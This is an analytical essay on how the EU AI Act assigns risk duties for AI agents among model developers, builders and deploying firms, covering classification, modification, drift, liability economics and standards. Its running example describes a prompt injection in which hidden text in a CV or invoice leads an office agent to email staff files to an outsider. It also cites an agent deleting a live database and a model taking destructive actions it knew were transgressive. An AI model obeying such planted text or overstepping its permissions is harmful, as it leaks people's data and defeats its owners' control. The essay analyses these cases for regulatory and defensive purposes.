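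Existing usage policies may not count as exclusions. OpenAI requires human review for high-stakes employment decisions, which implies that customers may use its products in recruitment if a human reviews those decisions. An authority could therefore read the requirement as a condition on an intended use. A builder that wants to stay out of the high-risk category would need to exclude recruitment entirely, and its salespeople would need to stop demonstrating that use.

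Obeying the exclusion wouldn't have protected the staff files. Suppose the firm never gives the agent a CV but asks it to process a supplier's invoice that contains the same hidden instructions. The agent emails the same files to the same stranger. Processing invoices isn't a high-risk use, so the builder would have had no duty under *Article 9* to foresee this. The danger came from the agent's permissions and the hostile text, but the Act classifies systems by their use. The Replit database deletion would probably fall outside the high-risk rules for the same reason, since building an ordinary business application isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

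### Whether a possible use is an intended use

A provider could object that the Commission treats possible uses as intended ones. A word processor can produce a forged contract, but nobody would say its maker intended this. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intends and covers foreseeable uses in a separate definition. If an authority can treat a use as intended because it was "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", the two definitions start to overlap.

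Other parts of the law support this objection. The Act has a rule for companies that turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. Lawmakers must therefore have thought that some general-purpose systems weren't high-risk to begin with, even though people could use them in high-risk ways. The 2026 amendments also treat intention and foreseeability separately. They ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban applies if this is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The classification of recruitment tools has no such foreseeability test.

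The Commission has a good reply when a provider advertises its agent for "any office task". Ranking job applicants is an office task, so the provider's own words cover it, and the definition expressly includes sales material. Paragraph 12 begins with how the provider presents the system. Feasibility and foreseeability then help determine how seriously to take a broad claim. On this reading, the rule about changing a system's purpose is not redundant, because it still covers systems whose providers consistently excluded high-risk uses.

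The objection is stronger when the description is vaguer. A builder that offers "a helpful assistant for your team" has hardly said anything about recruitment, yet under the draft the assistant could still be high-risk because the builder failed to exclude high-risk uses. A court might find that this goes beyond the definition. The final guidelines would be clearer if they required some positive sign that the provider was offering the system for that use, such as a template for job adverts or a connection to recruitment software.

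If a provider's silence about high-risk uses makes its system high-risk, cautious providers will copy the whole list of those uses into their documents as exclusions, whether or not they expect anyone to comply. Many small firms will still use the same agents for hiring, but with less information from the provider than they would get for a supported use. The 2022 Council text would have handled this better, because a provider couldn't have relied on an exclusion if it had good reason to expect misuse.

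### Faroldi's objection to the product model

In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) thinks the Act treats agents as products, even though sufficiently general ones don't behave like products. Faroldi directs a centre for reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia and worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. He argues that risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and workable estimates of how likely and how severe the harms are. He thinks agents undermine all three and that more careful testing won't restore them.

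He says that a statement of purpose as broad as "helping users" is useless for identifying risks, while any statement specific enough to be useful would misdescribe the agent. His objection holds for a complete risk assessment, but the Act doesn't require one for every use. The provider can check its agent against a finite list of high-risk uses and then assess those it hasn't excluded. This is a lot of work for a provider that wants to sell an agent for everything, but it is possible, and the amount of work gives the provider a reason to narrow its claims.

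On misuse, Faroldi argues that an agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated. A coffee machine can be misused in only a few ways, whereas a coding agent can do almost anything a computer can. But the Act covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and doesn't require a provider to list every sequence. As in negligence law, a provider can group many sequences into one category, such as "the agent sends private files to an outsider", and restrict the email tool to guard against them all. Faroldi's argument is stronger when an agent can write and run its own code.

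He is most persuasive on probability and severity, because an agent can change the conditions that determine the harm. If it shares a folder with the whole company to save time, later mistakes in that folder become more serious, and a test that started with the folder private would underestimate the damage. The Act requires providers to keep reviewing risks and to use data collected after the sale. That helps them notice new problems, but some customers will already have suffered from them. It also doesn't tell providers how to set a meaningful threshold before release.

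Faroldi doesn't think the chapter on general-purpose models fills the gap. It covers "systemic risks", but these too depend on what is reasonably foreseeable. The accompanying code of practice relies on measures such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but an agent may do harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. For example, opening a staff file and then sending an email may leak the file's contents. This is a fair criticism of filters that examine one output at a time. Rules enforced outside the model, like those in *Sapien*, can check later actions against earlier ones, though they are less reliable on long tasks.

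#### Bounded and general agents

He still accepts that quantitative risk assessment can work for an agent in a sufficiently closed environment, such as a coding agent in an isolated workspace. He suggests two measures. One is the expected gap between the agent's performance and that of an ideally aligned agent in the same setting. The other is the sum of the probabilities that the agent will break each of a set of rules during a run.

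Suppose an agent that screens CVs opens a forbidden file in 0.2% of runs, emails an outsider in 0.1%, and invents a qualification in 1%. The sum is 1.3%, or about 13 broken rules in 1,000 runs. A plain sum counts an invented qualification the same as a leak, so an assessor would also have to weigh each rule by the harm that breaking it causes. The probabilities would still come from tests, and it is hard to find a realistic mix of cases to test.

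This concession covers much of the office case. An agent that can read only one folder of CVs and email only the hiring manager works in a fairly closed environment, whatever else the underlying model could do. A provider could offer the agent for recruitment with those restrictions and assess it in the ordinary way.

Faroldi wants developers to design truly general agents to treat legal duties as reasons for action, as people are supposed to. He doesn't think product rules or physical restraints can govern such agents on their own. But his argument requires agents that respond to moral and legal reasons. He says sufficiently general ones will do so "by construction if properly designed", which assumes the hardest part has been solved. Claude Mythos 5 took destructive actions that it recognised as transgressive, which suggests that recognising a rule doesn't guarantee obeying it. An agent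 that normally obeys the law could also be deceived about the facts, for instance by a CV that describes the stranger as the firm's auditor.

His immediate recommendations are more useful, and neither requires a new law. He wants the EU's AI Office to commission an independent study of whether Article 9 can be applied meaningfully to agents already on the market, and to report where it works and where it doesn't. He also wants the standards for high-risk systems to include a separate method for agents, based on the chance that an agent breaks defined rules over a whole run.

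### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation of 8 July, which came into force on 27 July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

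The definitions already apply, but the builder in the office case would have no duty to carry out the *Article 9* process before December 2027, and might have none for some time afterwards. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If the builder sold its first office agent in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the requirements.

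Agents change often, so many will lose the exemption when their builders replace the model or add a powerful tool. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, and whether a change counts as one depends partly on what the provider foresaw in its original conformity assessment. An exempt agent will often have had no such assessment, so an authority would have to decide what to compare the new version with.

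## Who is responsible under the AI Act when several firms build and use one agent?

The AI Act divides responsibility for an agent among the company that trains the model, the company that sells the agent and the company that uses it. The seller normally has the heaviest duties, but they can move to a customer that changes the agent or its purpose. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that runs on another company's model comes under two sets of rules, one for the general-purpose AI model and one for the AI system.

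| Role under the Act | In the office case | Main duties | Apply from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of the model | The developer | Document the model (Article 53); for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | August 2025 |
| Provider of the system | The builder | If the agent is high-risk, manage its risks, test it, document it and register it | December 2027 |
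| Deployer | The 40-person firm | If the agent is high-risk, follow the instructions, supervise it and monitor it (Article 26) | December 2027 |

Until December 2027, the developer is therefore the only company in the office case with substantial duties in force, and it has no contact with the firm.

### What each company has to do

Under Article 53, the developer must document its model for the authorities. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information about its capabilities and limitations, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. The builder needs to know, for example, whether the model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents. The firm that buys the finished agent has no right to this information, because it doesn't build on the model.

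Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must evaluate these models, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it does so. A weakness that let attackers hijack the same agent at thousands of firms might count as a systemic risk, but a leak of one firm's staff files would be far too small.

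Article 26 requires the firm to use a high-risk agent according to the instructions, have trained people with real authority supervise it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The firm must also tell applicants that it is using the agent to help decide about them. If it has reason to think the agent is creating a risk, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. How well the firm can do this depends on the builder. A manager knows which emails to check if the builder's instructions warn that hidden text in CVs has caused data leaks, but not if they warn only of "possible errors".

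Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. The Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment on 16 November 2026, alongside its announcement *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The requirement mainly concerns public services, and Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) criticise it in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* for leaving out private employers. The firm in the office case therefore wouldn't have to make the assessment.

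### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. It doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any standards for models, according to European Parliament Research.

Under the Code's safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, a developer looking for systemic risks has to consider the model's ability to act autonomously and plan far ahead, the tools it can use, how closely people supervise it, and its interactions with other AI systems. The developer should test the model with tools and control software like those it will be used with. The Code's list of possible safeguards includes ways to keep groups of agents safe, such as technical means of identifying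 the model behind an agent.

The Code also describes in some detail how a developer should organise itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a developer must assign internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. This allocation applies within the developer, so it doesn't settle what the developer may leave to the builder.

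Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, a policy organisation, find that gap in three places. The Code doesn't specify how far a developer must go in assessing the "foreseeable" integration of its model into agents. It also doesn't describe an adequate plan against losing control of an agent. Finally, it acknowledges that agents may cause harm by interacting, even when no single model output is harmful, but leaves unclear whether the developer must address this.

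The uncertainty about integration seems the easiest to reduce. A developer can't predict every product, but it knows that builders will connect its model to email, files and web pages, because they already do. The Commission could name a few common combinations that every developer must test, including an agent that reads a stranger's document, has access to private files and can send messages. Responsibility for harm from interacting agents is harder to assign, since the developer of one model may be unable to test it with competitors' agents.

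### How another company becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online text that marks the 2026 amendments, lists the ways in which a deployer or any other company takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
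- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that resells a CV-screening agent under its own brand is an example of the first. The last matters most for general-purpose agents and is the hardest to apply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, begins with an easy case. A company licenses a general-purpose AI system and writes a template that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't altered the licensed software.

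In Schnurr's harder case, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. The HR staff rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would make providers of a great many deployers. His worry is reasonable, but a comparison table that leaves out someone's best qualification can keep them from getting an interview even if a person does the ranking.

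An agent may also enter a high-risk area without anyone choosing to use it there. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear her inbox, and it reads a job application, decides that the candidate is unsuitable and sends a rejection. The manager didn't ask for a recruitment decision, and the builder may have ruled out that use. CERRE (2025) observed that agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices, but here nobody chose to deploy the agent in recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes isn't well suited to such agents. If a builder tells customers that its agent isn't for recruitment, a practical answer would be to make the builder responsible for keeping the agent from recruiting on its own.

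William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A builder therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent extract job applicants' qualifications, another score them and a third draft the rejections, then describing each as a harmless office tool.

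A company that changes the model itself faces a separate test. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), it can become the provider of a new model if the change uses a third as much computing as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the change would have to use 10²⁵, the amount of training at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. Those who do are responsible only for their own modification, according to CMS. A builder that only adds tools and instructions leaves the developer's role unchanged.

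### New tools, new models and memory

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed. Schnurr explains that the modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

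Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The table lists the changes he considers and their likely results.

| Change | Who makes it | Substantial modification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Also assess current staff for promotion, using attendance records and a new video-analysis feature | The retailer | Probably, unless the original assessment anticipated it |
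| Rank applicants for every job at the company | The retailer | Unclear, because the use is still recruitment |
| Retrain the model on the last 12 months of applications | The retailer | Unclear; this resembles maintenance but may change accuracy for some groups |
| Change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off in the seller's own settings menu | The retailer | Unclear; no code changes, but the risks may |
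| Replace the underlying model with a newer version | The seller | Depends on what the original assessment covered |

Because so much depends on the original assessment, providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make it. The builder of an office agent could declare in advance that customers may connect any email account and that the agent may switch between three named models. The builder would then need fewer new assessments later, but would have to test the agent with all three models in the original one. If authorities accepted a broad declaration without supporting tests, builders could avoid reassessment almost indefinitely.

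New tools and new models both deserve this attention. Anthropic's browser tests showed how much an agent's resistance to attacks can depend on its model, and a new model that improves resistance may still make shortlists less fair. If the developer hosts the model and updates it without notice, the agent can change even though the builder has changed nothing. Builders can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed version of the model and advance warning of changes.

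A change in one system can also affect another, unchanged system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk, and a second uses the scores to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients, as its original assessment planned. The alarm system was tested with the old scores, so it may now work less well. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination has become riskier.

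#### Drift

An agent's memory can gradually change how it behaves. Suppose the office agent saves notes on what the manager likes, and she happens to reject three applicants with career breaks. Even with the same model and code as on the day of sale, the agent may start ranking such applicants lower, which would put many parents at a disadvantage.

When a system continues to learn, the Act doesn't treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. But this exception only helps a provider that can tell whether its agent's changes are among those it documented. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

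Their conclusion is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A builder can log every note the agent saves, let the customer delete notes, and regularly test each customer's agent on the same set of CVs. Suppose the agent at first shortlists 20% of 500 test CVs with career breaks. On a repeat run, chance would typically move that rate by less than two percentage points, so a fall to 15% would stand out. A small firm that receives 50 such applications a year couldn't detect the same fall from its own results, because chance would typically move its shortlisting rate by almost six points. The builder therefore has to supply the test, even though the memory that caused the drift belongs to the customer's copy.

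Small updates can add up in the same way. If 12 monthly updates each raise the success rate of hidden-text attacks by 0.1 percentage points, no single update looks important, but after a year the rate is 1.2 points higher. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, with a periodic check on whether a series of them adds up to a substantial modification. Without that check, a provider could change an agent completely in small steps. Apple and Microsoft, which update their software constantly, are among the CERRE members that supported or commented on his work, but the periodic check would add to their duties.

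### What the first provider and its suppliers still owe

When another company becomes the provider of a system, the first company stops being its provider but has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments to *Article 25*, this help includes, where relevant, technical documents good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing.

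None of this applies if the first provider has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that it remains unclear, among other things, where this exclusion has to appear and whether the provider must back it with technical measures. He also finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, which may have thousands of customers and know little about how they use its product.

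Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the supplier will give. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to model providers and make breaches punishable. The amended rule expressly mentions AI models.

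The rule on suppliers has no exclusion like the one for first providers. A builder that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses may therefore have no obligations as the first provider but still have to help as a supplier if a customer makes its agent part of a high-risk system. Schnurr considers this an open question. Recital 85, in DATUREX's reproduction of the Act, favours cooperation by the makers of general-purpose systems "unless provided otherwise", so it doesn't settle the question.

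Written agreements suit a company that buys and installs a component better than they suit an agent, which may pick a service while it is running. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the operator of a search engine may not know that a high-risk system is using it. If an agent looks up an applicant's former employer, its provider is unlikely to have a written agreement with every website involved. One solution would be to restrict a high-risk agent to services whose suppliers have signed such an agreement. This would make the agent less flexible but its operating envelope clearer.

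The agreements become even more complicated when a builder rents a model through a cloud platform. The builder has a contract with the platform and perhaps none with the model's developer, so the platform would have to pass on information it may not have.

Suppliers that publish tools, services or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement. For example, a volunteer who publishes a program for reading PDF files under such a licence doesn't need one with the builder. The exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones, though the Act doesn't specify how a developer should reach an agreement with everyone who downloads its model. As Schnurr notes, the exception also doesn't cover a web service merely because it is free to use.

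### The office agent with and without an exclusion

Suppose the builder releases the office agent in 2028, when the high-risk duties for recruitment apply, and the firm uses it as before.

In one version, all of the builder's material clearly excludes recruitment and every other high-risk use, and says customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. The agent isn't high-risk when the firm buys it, but by using it to rank applicants, the firm probably changes its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Schnurr thinks using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely have this effect, though the firm might dispute it.

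The 40-person firm would then have to assess the agent's resistance to hostile CVs, write technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. It would need to know a good deal about the agent's design, but the exclusion frees the builder from having to provide that information. The firm could argue that the builder still owes help as a supplier, but it might lose. Article 53 doesn't help, because the developer's information goes to the builder rather than the firm.

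In practice the firm can't meet a provider's obligations, so it should use a product made for recruitment instead. This result is sensible if the manager knows the rule, but she may not. The builder could prevent the problem far more easily than the firm by making an agent that refuses to rank applicants and refers the manager to a suitable product.

In the other version, the builder sells the agent "for any office task" and excludes no uses. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, recruitment is then part of the intended purpose, so the agent is high-risk from the start.

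| | Recruitment clearly excluded | Nothing excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of the recruitment system | Probably the firm | The builder |
| Who must prepare for hostile CVs | The firm | The builder |
| What the builder owes the firm | Perhaps nothing | Instructions with test results and known weaknesses |
| Written agreement with the model's developer | The firm would need one but has no contract with the developer | The builder needs one |
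| The firm's duties | A provider's and a deployer's | A deployer's |

The firm can still be at fault in this second version. If the instructions were to keep staff files out of recruitment runs and the firm connected them anyway, it broke Article 26. As in product liability, connecting files through the builder's own menu is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But if the firm's programmer wrote a connection that bypassed the approval step for outgoing email, the firm might become the provider, even though the builder had excluded nothing.

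Most of the duties can thus fall on either company for the same leak, depending on what the builder wrote in its sales material. If that material contains an exclusion, the duties move from the builder, which can restrict the email tool for every customer, to a company that may not know the restriction exists. Any fine for breaking the Act goes to the state, not to the employees whose files leaked.

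### The guidelines on Article 25

*Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed both among the guidance planned for 2026. In May the Commission said it was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines, and they don't appear to have been published by 5 December.

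In the meantime, companies can agree by contract who will supply documents, run tests and give notice of updates. But Article 25 lets a contract reallocate a provider's duties only for rebranding. If a firm changes an agent's purpose to recruitment, a clause naming the builder as the provider may help the firm recover its costs, but it probably won't stop an authority from treating the firm as the provider.

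## Should the developer, the deployer or a public body define and test the conditions?

Under the AI Act, a sentence in the builder's sales material can determine whether the builder or its customer has to prepare an agent for CVs written to manipulate it. A better rule would consider who knows about a condition, who can deal with it at little expense, and who is harmed if nobody does.

### The case for each

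The main argument for the developer is that it can fix a fault once for everyone. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, most attacks worked against Opus 4.6 and almost none against Mythos Preview. No deployer could have produced that improvement by being careful. Developers also know about test failures they never published, and Abungu argues that they chose to build systems nobody can fully predict, which is another reason to give them the job. Some developers also sell the finished agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. Such a developer decides how broadly to advertise the agent and can earn more from a broader claim, so it's fair to make it test what it claims. If a separate builder sells the agent, this last argument applies to the builder, which can also restrict the email tool for all its customers in one update.

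The deployer chooses the agent's tasks, tools and permissions, and it knows its own data. In the office case, only the firm could know that the staff folder includes medical notes, or that the holiday policy on the shared drive is two years out of date. The developer has never seen those files, so it can't test the agent on them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that risks from agents often emerge when someone uses them in a new setting or gives them new abilities.

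The best reason to involve a public body is that neither the developer nor the deployer represents the employees. The two companies can agree on whatever limits suit them and leave outsiders with the losses. A public minimum would apply regardless of their contract. It would also stop a developer from undercutting its competitors by skipping tests, and let buyers compare products. Vehicle regulators already do some of this when they check a manufacturer's proposed limits and sometimes narrow them.

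The developer doesn't see the deployer's files, the deployer can't retrain the model, and a public body usually knows less about the agent than either of them. It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each condition who should define and test it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and prevention combined.

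Suppose 10,000 firms use an agent that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents. The developer can fix this for $2 million, or each firm can protect itself for $1,000. The firms would spend $10 million in total, so the developer should fix it. Now suppose another fault, with the same costs, appears only with files from an old payroll program that 50 of the firms use. Those firms can deal with it for $50,000 in total, so it would be wasteful to make the developer spend $2 million. The two options cost the same when a fault affects 2,000 firms. The developer should therefore handle some conditions and its customers should handle others, even for the same agent.

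Most real fixes are partial. Suppose the developer's fix prevents 80% of leaks, each firm's own measure prevents 95%, and the two fail independently, so that together they miss 1%. The table shows the total cost for 10,000 firms, including the cost of the leaks that still happen.

| Who acts | Expected loss of $3,000 per firm without any fix | Expected loss of $30,000 per firm without any fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
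| Nobody | $30 million | $300 million |
| Developer only | $8 million | $62 million |
| Firms only | $11.5 million | $25 million |
| Both | $12.3 million | $15 million |

The developer should act alone for the smaller loss, but both parties should act for the larger one. In that case, a rule that picks a single party would waste at least $10 million.

The figures are invented, and a court would rarely have real ones. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made this easier by suggesting that a court ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. For hidden text in documents, that party is usually the builder, and the firm in the office case, for example, wouldn't know there was anything to compare.

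### What the calculation misses

Calabresi's sum includes everyone's losses, but a company deciding what to spend normally counts only its own. In the negligence example, a $500 restriction on the email tool was worth buying to avoid an expected loss of about $2,860 a year. If employees bear 90% of that loss and can't recover it, the firm's share is about $286, and it saves money by leaving the tool unrestricted. Identifying the cheapest avoider doesn't help the employees unless the law makes that party pay.

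Small deployers also have trouble testing, though computing costs are probably not the main obstacle. At the price Hong and colleagues paid for their benchmark runs, 3,000 test runs would cost between $800 and $4,800. A small firm would struggle more to write realistic hostile CVs and to recognise which runs had failed. If the builder writes those tests once, all its customers can use them.

The case for having the developer define and test the conditions is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't update copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy may be able to train the safeguards away. Before release, the developer may still be the party that can act most easily. After release, the work falls to whoever builds an agent from the model. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both builder and deployer.

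### At least one accountable party

When several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

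Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Like Calabresi, they want accountability to reduce harm as efficiently as possible. They propose that society agree on baseline practices for developers, for the companies that build and run agents, and for users. After an accident, people could look for the party that didn't follow those practices.

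This would work well for the Replit deletion if the agreed practices had included separating test data from live data. It works less well when everybody follows the agreed practices and an attack succeeds anyway, because the principle still requires someone to be accountable. One party must then be accountable by default, but Shavit and colleagues don't say which. They had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and they set aside how several companies in the same role should share it.

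They do suggest that the answer may depend on the setting. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of the responsibility, whereas more might fall on the company behind a diagnostic app sold to consumers.

### Oversight of the layer that coordinates agents

The cheesecake example has only one agent. Companies increasingly use several, coordinated by a program that divides a job into parts, assigns each part to an agent, passes files between agents and decides when to pause for a human. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, call this layer orchestration and want oversight to shift toward it because new risks arise where agents interact.

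In a version of the office case, one agent reads CVs, another manages the staff files and a third sends email. None of them has all the permissions that the leak requires. But if the coordinating program passes along the instructions hidden in the CV, the second agent fetches the files and the third sends them. Tests of each agent alone could miss this, so someone has to test the combination. The builder can do that if it sells the three agents as a package, but if the firm bought them from three companies and connected them itself, only the firm has the whole system to test.

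Hacker and Holweg also consider special duties, similar to those model developers already have, for "base agents", which are general agents that many companies build on. In favour of such duties, they argue that dealing with a risk once at the source is cheaper than making every customer assess it. The tools and memory added to a model can also create risks that rules for models don't cover. An agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world could do great damage, but that use isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list.

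Their case against the idea is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer the Act already regulates, and that another set of rules would burden the many small companies that build agents. Liability law and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products whose main duties begin in December 2027, also cover some of the same issues. On balance, they see no major urgency for reform and consider the base agent more a theoretical idea than an established kind of product.

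That last judgement seems too cautious, at least for the office agent. A builder that sells one agent to thousands of firms "for any office task" already supplies something very like a base agent. Lawmakers could also exempt small builders by applying the duties only above a certain number of customers.

Hacker and Holweg's reading of the current Act would leave more work with the deployer. They argue that a general purpose alone doesn't make an agent high-risk, and that a customer that uses it for recruitment generally becomes the provider. The Commission's draft guidelines, which appeared a month later, would instead hold the builder to its broad description of the agent. Hacker and Holweg concede that the new provider would find compliance almost impossible, because the model's developer has much of the necessary information. They propose giving the provider a right to the developer's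 cooperation. That would help a large company, but the firm in the office case would still need to hire someone who could use the information.

They also propose rules for how often people must review autonomous agents in high-risk uses, what the reviews must cover and what records the deployer must keep. A minimum review frequency would set a public limit on one operating condition, the length of time an agent works without a human check.

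### What public bodies have written so far

European standards are the most likely source of a public minimum. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Because its requirements apply to a company's management system, it wouldn't specify which documents an agent must withstand.

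The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is more relevant. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), Germany's standards body took public comments on it until 11 November. iTeh Standards, which sells standards, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027 in its listing, *AI Risk Management*. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has clauses on intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and testing in real-world conditions. Under its definitions, foreseeable misuse can be deliberate. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

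The draft standard describes a process and leaves the limits to the provider. One provider could accept leaks from one in 1,000 hostile CVs, and another could accept leaks from one in 20. An authority might question the second figure, but the standard would contain no limit to judge it against.

A provider could comply with the draft standard and still be liable for a defect that only recent research had revealed. Under the draft, providers are to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, meaning accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. The Product Liability Directive sets a stricter test.

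The standard for robustness, which includes how well a system copes with errors and unusual inputs, is further behind. It was originally planned as Part 2 of a series, prEN 18229-2, but by July 2026 Part 2 was about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Robustness is now Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the German project and lists no draft. The high-risk duties for recruitment begin 16 months after that date.

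A separate draft on cybersecurity comes closer to naming conditions because, according to Nannini and colleagues, it identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. But they also found that the main surveys of attacks on agents were published too late to be considered in the January 2026 drafts, and that none of the drafts used "agent" as a separate category.

Haste and secrecy could weaken these standards. To save time, the standards organisations decided to let certain drafts skip the final vote after a successful public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then be considered for the next version. An expert who correctly points out that a draft ignores hidden text in documents could therefore have no effect on the first edition. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman,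 Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Transparency matters because the case for a public minimum depends on it serving people outside the industry.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary standards, which bind companies only if a law or contract requires them. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on securing agents, including ways to limit and monitor what an agent can access. The request mentioned prompt injection, a specific condition agents may face. In February, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative.

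Singapore's IMDA has gone furthest in describing operating conditions, including whether anyone can reverse an agent's actions. Its framework is also voluntary, and each organisation still sets its own limit on an agent's access.

A law could be more specific without listing tasks. For contracts, Hacker and Holweg suggest a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude at all, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets or making commitments above a fixed value, such as €1 million. Ordinary software could check the amount, whatever the agent was working on. The list could protect the firm's payment system but not its staff files, because leaking them doesn't involve a contract.

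### Insurers

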